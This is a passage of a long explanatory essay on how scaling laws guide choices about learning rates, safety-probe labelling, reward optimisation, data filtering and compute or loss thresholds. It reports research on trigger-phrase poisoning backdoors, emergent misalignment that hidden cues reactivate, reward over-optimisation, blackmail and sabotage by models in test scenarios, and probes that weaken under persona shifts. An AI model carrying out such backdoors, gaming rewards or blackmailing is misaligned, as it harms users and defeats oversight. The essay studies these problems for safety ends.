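Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, proved that a closely related condition, β > α/2, determines whether transfer is worthwhile. When it holds, an engineer with a large enough compute budget does better by tuning a small model and transferring the result than by spending the same compute on tuning the large model directly. They also showed that μP does not guarantee that the condition holds. In one artificial task, the best learning rate for a simple two-layer network stayed the same up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so an engineer who tested only narrower networks would not have seen the shift coming.

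Learning rates can also fail to transfer in realistic models. Many language models now use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the network share some of their calculations. *GQA-μP* (2026) found that a standard implementation of μP for such models passed the usual check of whether signals inside the network stay the same size as it widens, yet the learning rate did not transfer. μP also does not account for the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need lower learning rates even under μP, and corrected for this with a fitted cube-root rule.

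### Fitting a formula for the best rate

The other approach is to leave the model's setup alone, measure the best rate at several sizes and fit a formula, much as a scaling law does for loss. The most common form is

log η* = a log D + b log N + c

where η* is the best learning rate, D and N are the numbers of tokens and parameters as before, and a, b and c are fitted constants. One prominent example is Step Law, which Li and colleagues published in 2025 after about 3,700 training runs. For models with between 59 million and 1 billion parameters, its recommended settings gave a loss within 0.094% of the best that an exhaustive search could find.

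*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on much smaller models, with 0.25 to 2 million parameters. Across 25 combinations of model size and data, the learning rate it predicted was 2.4 to 6.6 times the best one, with a median of 4. In the first round of experiments, using Step Law's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6%, nearly 40 times the error inside its original range. A formula of the same shape still fitted the results well once its constants were re-estimated. The overshoot shrank as the models grew, but the experiments also used a different training text, vocabulary and warm-up period, so model size may not account for the whole error.

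Constants fitted in one laboratory can be badly wrong in another. In Step Law the best learning rate rises with the amount of data, D, roughly as D^0.31, but in the hypersphere study it fell as D^−0.32. The two used different training algorithms, and Step Law increased the batch size (the number of tokens per update) with the data while the hypersphere study kept it constant. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) notes that published exponents vary substantially with the data, the architecture and the training configuration. An engineer should therefore keep the form of a published law but refit its constants.

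Even a law fitted under the right conditions can fail at larger scales. Yang and colleagues trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens and held back the largest model as a test. The best learning rate followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot over moderate ranges, then curved upwards, so extrapolations from small runs were too low. The curve largely disappeared when they instead used the *effective* learning rate, which measures how far the direction of a weight matrix turns in one step. In most modern networks, only this direction affects the output, because normalisation layers cancel the matrix's overall size.

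Yang and colleagues also explained the bend. With weight decay, the size of the weights settles at an equilibrium. The effective learning rate is proportional to the learning rate before equilibrium and to its square root afterwards. Reaching equilibrium takes longer at low learning rates, and took more than 300,000 steps at the lowest rate they considered. Longer runs favour lower rates, so they spend more of their time before equilibrium, and a line fitted to shorter runs no longer applies. Engineers can use this modest piece of theory to see where to expect the simple law to fail, which they could not do from the law alone.

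The practical benefit was large. The table shows how much more compute the 707-million-parameter model would need, after training on 100 billion tokens, to make up for the error in its predicted rate. The trial runs used the full-size model on less data, which generally worked better than using smaller models on all the data.

| Cost of trial runs, as a share of a full-scale sweep | Extra compute, predicting the ordinary rate | Extra compute, predicting the effective rate |
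|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Yang and colleagues estimate the penalty at about 2% of the training compute when the trials use less than a fifth of the compute of a full-scale sweep. The table also shows when to stop testing. With the effective rate, increasing the trials from 13% to 38% of a full-scale sweep would save about half a percent of one run's compute, far less than the added trials would use.

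The effective rate may also give better predictions for methods that were not used to fit the law. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula for the loss curve to eight runs and applied it to two others that controlled the size of the weights differently. The formula's error was about a twelfth as large with the effective rate as with the ordinary rate.

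For the largest models, engineers can check these laws over only part of the range they need. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes how a team chose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters that was to train on 10 trillion tokens. Testing five rates for that long, even on a model a tenth of the size, would have used about half as much compute as the real run. The team instead fitted its law to runs of 255 to 350 billion tokens and confirmed that the law predicted nearly the best rate for runs of about 500 billion, a twentieth of the length of the real run. Relying on the law beyond that point was a reasonable risk because the loss changes little near the best rate, but nobody measured how close the final choice was to the optimum.

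### How thoroughly to tune small models

Small models are harder to tune than large ones. Lourie and colleagues picked hyperparameters at random and recorded how often the result came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. An engineer would need 37 random attempts at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, for a 95% chance of at least one such result.

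This seems to conflict with the hypersphere study, where the loss curve grew steeper in larger models. But 0.1 bits per character is a generous margin. If a token averages four characters, it is nearly 0.3 nats per token, about 40 times the gap that corresponded to a 17% loss in compute for Yang and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues also varied many hyperparameters together and increased the data along with the model, while in the hypersphere comparison only one hyperparameter changed and the data stayed fixed. An engineer with a larger model can expect to find a decent configuration more easily, but may still need to choose the best one carefully.

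Small models are sensitive to hyperparameters, which affects every forecast that starts from them. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, no law was visible. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. A researcher who stopped at 16 might have wrongly concluded that small models are unpredictable, because poor tuning hid the pattern.

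Such a search is practical because each run takes little compute. A model with 4 million parameters trains in less than an hour on a single graphics processor. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 of these small runs.

### How extrapolation magnifies sampling error

Even a well-tuned law can give inaccurate forecasts when extrapolated too far. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same law several times from independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged farther out because they implied very different values for the irreducible error. At small sizes, the irreducible error is hard to separate from the other terms of the formula, so the data barely constrain it. As the model grows, those other terms shrink and the forecast depends increasingly on the irreducible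 error.

An invented example shows how fast the problem grows. Let x be compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, and suppose that two samples give these laws:

- loss = 1.5 + 2.5x^−0.100
- loss = 1.9 + 2.1x^−0.125

Between x = 1 and x = 64, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats, which could easily be noise. At x = 1,000,000, they differ by about 0.15 nats. Both curves fit the data, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

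This matters most when engineers use scaling laws to choose between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared putting normalisation layers before each block of calculations (pre-norm) with putting them after it (post-norm). They fitted laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better over that range and was easier to tune. When they let each design have its own irreducible error, the extrapolated curves crossed, which favoured post-norm at sizes beyond those tested. When they assumed the same irreducible error for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. Because the data could not test which assumption was right, they relied on the comparison near the sizes they had tested and chose pre-norm. The field had also settled on pre-norm after several years of larger experiments.

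Errors in a transferred learning rate can also grow with scale. The hypersphere study tuned three training recipes on its smallest model and carried the settings up to a model with 3.8 billion parameters. One recipe, which lacked the corrections for depth and training length, looked better than the baseline at intermediate sizes, but at the largest size the baseline could have reached the same loss with 70% of the compute. When the same training method included the corrections, the baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match it.

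### What reliable tuning does for safety

Reliable tuning prevents some expensive failures. The hypersphere study monitored six signs of instability, such as runaway internal signals, in models with 0.9 to 13 billion parameters, all trained with the same transferred learning rate. None of the six got worse as the models grew. A developer whose runs are normally this stable wastes less money on restarts and has more reason to investigate when the loss behaves unexpectedly.

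It also makes small experiments more trustworthy. For example, a safety researcher might test whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. If the researcher tunes the standard architecture better than the new one, any difference between the models may come from the tuning. A university group can rule this out when thorough searches take little compute. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to experiments that keep the training data fixed, because only then do models with equal loss have similar capabilities. This excludes many safety experiments, since researchers often want to test the effect of changing the data.

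The same techniques help developers build more capable models for less money. A recipe that is 1.58 times as efficient lets a developer reach a given loss with about 63% of the compute, whatever the model is for.

The main limitation is that all of these results concern loss. The loss curve is flat at the chosen learning rate because the engineer chose the rate that minimises loss. Nothing makes a measure of behaviour flat at the same point. If M is the rate at which a model deceives its users, then near ν*

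M(ν) ≈ M(ν*) + T(ν − ν*)

where T is the slope of M, and there is no reason for T to be zero. Reducing the error in ν by a factor of 10 reduces the cost in loss by a factor of 100, but it reduces the change in behaviour by only a factor of 10. T may well be so small that this makes no practical difference, and how far training settings do change behaviour is an empirical question. But the loss cannot settle it. Two learning rates at equal distances on either side of ν* give almost the same loss, and an engineer who looked only at the loss would treat the two resulting models as interchangeable even if one of them were much more deceptive.

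## Choosing data, rewards and monitors

Developers choose fine-tuning examples and rewards to shape a model's behaviour, and they build monitors to catch bad behaviour in the finished model. Most of these choices require only a ranking of the options. A developer who knows that one dataset will produce a more deceptive model than another can reject it without knowing how deceptive either model would be.

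A ranking can be backwards, however, and the loss won't show it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and then asked them unrelated questions. In most cases, the answers became more harmful as the training loss fell, even though a falling loss normally suggests that training is going well.

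### Budgeting labels for a monitor

A *safety probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as they process text, and estimates whether there is a problem, such as a harmful request. Probes need very little extra computation, so a company can run one on every conversation. But each new model needs a new probe, and someone has to label the examples used to train it. The company wants to set the labelling budget before it trains any probes for the new model.

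In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how a probe's error depends on model size and the number of labels. They trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. The six tasks included recognising false statements, flattery and harmful requests hidden in documents. Each dataset paired examples that differed only in the part that determined the label, which made it hard for a probe to succeed by using superficial clues. The error is the chance that a probe rates a random harmless example as more suspicious than a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

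For a probe that reads every layer of the network, they fitted

F = A/N^α

error = F + (0.5 − F) × B/(B + D√N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, D is the number of labels, and A, α and B are constants. F is the floor, the error that remains even with unlimited labels. The fraction at the end of the second formula is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. Because D appears multiplied by √N, a model four times as large needs only half as many labels to cover the same share.

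For the Qwen2.5 family of models and the task of recognising false statements, A was 0.15, α was 0.22 and B was 3,400. These values give a model with 7 billion parameters an error floor of about 0.098. The formula gives an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, but increasing that to a million would reduce the error by only 0.005 more. A company could use the formula to decide when to stop labelling. As with learning rates, it would have to refit the constants for its own models, since B ranged from 400 to 3,400 across the five families.

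Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. An error of 0.02 is more than a third of the best Qwen2.5 probe's total error, which was 0.056. Predictions this accurate are good enough to set a rough budget, but not to promise how many harmful requests a monitor will miss.

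The laws are also useful for comparing options. When used to choose between two probe designs for a larger model, they led to the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for a fixed rule based on the number of labels. When they led to the worse design, the extra error averaged only 0.006, since most of the wrong choices were between nearly equal designs.

The laws were less reliable for choosing between more labels and a larger model. They correctly predicted the cheaper way to reach a target error in 73% of 45 cases, compared with 58% for the best alternative rule. In every case, one option cost at least twice as much as the other, so each wrong choice at least doubled the cost. That loss is tolerable if the company only wastes money and still gets a working probe.

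All of these tests used examples built in the same way as the training examples, and a model in real use may behave quite differently. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that a model encodes a trait such as assertiveness differently when a prompt gives it a different persona, and that probes vary in effectiveness as a result. A probe trained on a model's usual assistant persona may therefore become less effective as the model departs from that persona, which is when the company would most want it to work.

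### How far to optimise a reward

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it. Because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, optimising past a certain point raises the score but makes the answers worse. This is known as *over-optimisation*, and it means the developer has to decide when to stop.

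Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for this. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones and checked what happened to the gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold reward followed

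best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β. Stopping 20% before or after the peak loses only 4% of the gain, or about 2% for reinforcement learning. A small error here therefore does as little harm as a small error in the learning rate. But the developer cannot find the peak by watching the score, which keeps rising after the gold reward has started to fall. In best-of-n, going twice the ideal distance loses the whole gain, and going further leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

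Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n version of the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made it possible to predict the peak for other sizes. The distances do not carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, which moves the model much further for the same improvement. A stopping point taken from best-of-n would therefore be far too early for reinforcement learning.

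*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise followed by a fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

The original study found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data, which is the quantity a developer pays for. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Optimising with limited data is like picking the best of many random draws with only a noisy idea of which is best. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log m), and they proved a similar limit on the gain in true reward:

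gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Setting K much smaller than log(pM) leaves some of the collected information unused, while setting it much larger allows extra optimisation that can bring no further gain and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies raising K by only about 2.3.

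Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain was very nearly linear in √log M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model), although a line in log M fitted almost as well. Over that 500-fold range, √log M rises by only 40%, so further improvement takes many more labels. They used an AI model's preferences throughout and selected among existing answers instead of retraining the language model, so developers should treat the rule as a rough starting point for K, which is still useful because the peak is wide.

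### How strictly to filter data

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such *poisoning* requires a roughly fixed number of documents. If it required a fixed percentage of the data instead, it would become harder as models grew.

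They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

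A developer should therefore specify a filter by the number of malicious documents it may let through, rather than by their share of the training data. Suppose at most 0.001% of the training tokens may be malicious. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, could receive about 70 of them. That is fewer than the number with which the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model could receive about 1,550, six times the number with which the attack succeeded. If a filter removes 99% of malicious documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000.

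The developer needs to know how the number of poisoned documents required for an attack changes as models and their training data grow, and needs evidence that this relationship persists in models larger than 13 billion parameters. It makes little practical difference whether the true minimum is 150 or 250, but someone who scaled up the 600-million-parameter result in proportion to the data would expect an attack on the larger model to need about 5,400 documents. Later training also matters, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

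Pretraining loss is useless for detecting an attack this small. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the model's average loss on them changed by 10 nats, its overall loss would change by less than 0.00002 nats.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

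A developer could not have reliably predicted this effect from experiments on other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23 percentage points. But of 12 open models, only two showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and six never showed it. A team that tried the dataset on a few small open models would probably have concluded that it was harmless. Models that scored better on alignment before fine-tuning also tended to deteriorate more.

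Dubiński and colleagues tested mixing good examples with bad ones as a remedy, by combining insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for the one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31% and 43%.

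The cue can be much less obvious than a coding format. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o was trained on a mix of recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes for other food. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

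Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations also failed to remove the problem when the prompt resembled code. *Inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, didn't remove it either. That statement later triggered the behaviour, as did harmless statements with a similar form. These remedies reduced misbehaviour even when cues were present, and a developer may reasonably use them, but they were much less effective than results on the standard questions suggested.

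### Predicting the effect from the data

In 2025, researchers proposed using *persona vectors* to spot harmful datasets before training on them. These vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. If a dataset's examples lie further along the flattery direction than the model's own answers would, fine-tuning on them should make the model flatter more. This would work well for a developer choosing between datasets, who only needs to know which is worse. But the method assumes that a direction measured in one context means the same thing in another, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives a reason to doubt that.

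Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each test question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. If the scores were normally distributed, ranking a random pair of questions by these predictions would give the right order about 65% to 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to help an auditor decide which questions to check first, but far too inaccurate to justify skipping the ones that look safe.

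They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. By one measure, the shifts were more alike when the model had represented the questions similarly before fine-tuning. This fits the fishing-trip result, in which bad behaviour spread to prompts that resembled the training data.

A developer can correctly rank two datasets and still make a model more misaligned by training on the better one. In another of their experiments, they built two datasets from chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers unsurprisingly caused more misalignment, but the upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment.

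### Training on cases like the test

Developers also choose data specifically to improve behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix the blackmail problem mentioned earlier. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Each scenario gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail or sabotage. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after fine-tuning on different data.

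| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

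The last two datasets do equally well on this test. In a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on the advice conversations did best, although it had trained on one twenty-eighth as much data as the other model and on nothing resembling the test.

The quality of the answers mattered more than their subject. In the last stage of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of misbehaviour was 1% with this step and 19% without it. Both versions covered the same topics and gave broadly the same advice, so someone choosing between them might easily have expected them to work equally well.

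It isn't clear how widely these lessons apply. Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. It reports that improvements from such documents survived reinforcement learning. But in the OpenAI experiment described earlier, documents about well-behaved AI gave about the same results in realistic tests as documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results could be right for their own settings. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

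### When a ranking is enough

When a developer compares the harmfulness of two models, any test error that is the same for both cancels out, as in the earlier example of two data mixes. The ranking is wrong only if the errors differ by more than the true rates of harm do, and in the opposite direction.

Random errors are not too damaging either. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For each extra point of score, the expected true reward rises by

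V/(V + W)

where V is the variance of the true reward and W is the variance of the noise. This is always positive, so the answer with the highest score is still the best bet, however noisy the score. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any apparent improvement is real. But in their experiments the true reward eventually fell as the score rose, which this kind of noise cannot explain. Optimisation was finding answers that the reward model overrated.

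Training one model on scenarios like the test lowers its measured rate of harm by more than its true rate. The other model's error stays the same, so the errors no longer cancel when the two are compared. Mixing good conversations into the training data causes a similar problem, because it improved answers to the standard questions much more than answers to questions with a cue. In each case, the developer's choice of training changed how well the test worked.

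A ranking is therefore enough when the developer compares the candidates on the behaviour that matters, as Wu and Wei did when they compared probes by their error on the task itself. A ranking becomes unreliable when it is based on a proxy that the candidates affect differently. Even a relevant test can mislead if it is too narrow. On some individual questions, Dubiński and colleagues found less misalignment in models trained on *more* insecure code, and the effect persisted when they repeated the training with different random seeds. A developer who compared the datasets using only one of those questions would have chosen the worse dataset.

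Developers can reduce the risk by never using some of their tests to choose training data, and by varying the prompts. Separate tests don't help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better. Varying the prompts works best when the developer knows which cues to try. In the fish experiment, the researchers had written the poisonous recipes themselves, so they knew to ask about fishing trips. A company that has trained a model on billions of documents usually won't know which were harmful or what the harmful ones had in common.

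## Setting compute and loss thresholds

A developer choosing between two datasets can train small models on both and test them, but a legislature that wants closer scrutiny of dangerous models has to write its rule before most of those models exist. The usual solution is to set a threshold on something every developer can measure, such as training compute, and to treat models on one side of it differently.

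### How accurate the line must be

A threshold sorts models into two classes, so nobody has to know exactly how dangerous each one is. How many false positives (harmless models subject to the stricter rules) are acceptable depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Suppose developers will train 100 large models next year, two of them dangerous. A low compute threshold covers 30 models, including both dangerous ones. A high one covers five, including one of the two. The low threshold covers one more dangerous model and 24 more harmless ones. It is the better choice if covering that extra dangerous model prevents more than 24 times as much harm as wrongly covering a harmless one causes.

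| Consequence of crossing the line | Cost per harmless model caught | Loss that catching the extra dangerous model must avert |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a report | $100,000 | $2.4 million |
| An outside audit | $5 million | $120 million |
| A ban on the training run | $500 million | $12 billion |

The costs are invented, although $500 million is roughly the compute bill for one of the largest training runs. A legislature can be very imprecise about who must file a report, but it needs much better evidence to ban a run, even though a ban averts more harm than a report, which helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

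A regulator can also use the threshold as a filter and then evaluate the models it catches. The evaluation clears most of the false positives, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the filter missed. If the filter catches 95% of dangerous models and the evaluation recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. A first filter should therefore catch too many models rather than too few.

### The lines now in force

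Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so officials can correct some errors in both directions.

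California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A 2023 federal order had required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

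Neither the European nor the Californian threshold prohibits anything by itself, but some proposed thresholds would. Ansari describes a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would stop working on a run once it reached a fixed number of operations. Nobody has built a working prototype of such metering. By one estimate, it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years before enough chips had it. Regulators now rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. That is probably adequate when an honest figure leads to paperwork, but a company has a much stronger motive to understate its compute if the truth would end the run.

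### Compute as a first filter

Governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in 2024. They recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and advise against using it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Compute suits this role because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before the run begins. The developer can estimate it by multiplying six FLOP by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, while an evaluation of dangerous capabilities requires a trained model and people who know how to test it. Large runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. According to Ansari, classifiers based on power use, network traffic and similar signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The tests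 were in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

The count does not have to be exact either. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a developer who miscounts by a factor of two is off by about six months of growth. That error could misclassify a run close to the threshold, but it would have little effect on the rule as a whole.

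The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to the rule, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training*. She argues that the link between training compute and risk changes over time, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or chooses the best of many attempts. The European threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses when it answers.

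Figures from Anthropic now support part of this objection. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed using less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss those models. Outsiders had generally assumed that they used far more compute, so a legislator who relied on the best public estimates would have set the wrong threshold.

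Defenders of thresholds usually reply that compute was meant only as a pre-screen, and that regulators should add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Evaluations can clear harmless models above the threshold, but dangerous models below it would still be missed because nobody has to evaluate them. The practical remedy is to lower the threshold, which the table above suggests is acceptable if crossing it triggers only a report. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a reporting rule.

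The assumptions behind a threshold can also change faster than the law. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that regulators assumed larger pretraining runs would drive progress, just as that approach seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. By late 2026, OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than ever. A rule based only on pretraining or only on inference-time reasoning would have missed a source of progress within two years.

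### How tightly compute limits performance

To defend a particular line, a legislature needs to know how capable a model below it could become. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 open models and six benchmarks. They looked at models after post-training, since that is the form people use. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below. The boundary rises with compute along an S-shaped curve:

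boundary = q₀ + R / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

Here C is pretraining compute, q₀ is the lowest value of the boundary, R is the total rise, and a and b determine where the rise happens and how steep it is. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

A boundary used in law needs to hold for later models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against those from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 2%, so at most about 4% exceeded it. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to ask for a report, but not for decisions where a single exception could be disastrous.

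The periods were only about three months long, whereas laws last for years, and the test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. A longer check is more encouraging, because the curves, which came from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, still held on most tasks for 2,400 other models with release dates up to March 2026. Compute accounts for only part of the S-shaped curve's accuracy. A boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points on new models, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

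Mathematics was the clear exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Parameter count differs from compute, because a small model can train on an enormous amount of text. Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics boundary had moved mainly at high levels of compute.

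A compute threshold may therefore last longer for dangers that depend on knowledge than for those that depend on reasoning. None of the six benchmarks measures hacking or weapons design. Each of these might depend on both knowledge and reasoning, so a regulator can't assume that the stable result applies to them.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a threshold based on a different quantity, log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which teaches it to compress text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that gives the next token a high probability can store it in few bits. Pachocki suggests that companies compare their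 models by log-perplexity and gives OpenAI's own figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token (geometric average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model with major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the post's central passage, which calls for limits that all developers agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Progress would be judged by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and further limits would follow. The proposal is voluntary and temporary, but it is still a prohibition, so it needs more accurate predictions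 than a reporting rule does.

Loss has an important advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, reaching a given result in 2025 took about 1/44 as much compute as in 2019. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below any legal threshold, but even a fraction of these efficiency gains would soon undermine a fixed compute threshold. A loss threshold would still apply, because a more efficient run reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

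Developers can also forecast loss very accurately. The Delphi forecast described earlier was off by 0.2%, which would be 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. Pachocki's window is 0.02 wide. A developer with forecasts that good could tell before a run whether it would cross the threshold, but it is much harder to know what the loss means.

### When equal loss means equal capability

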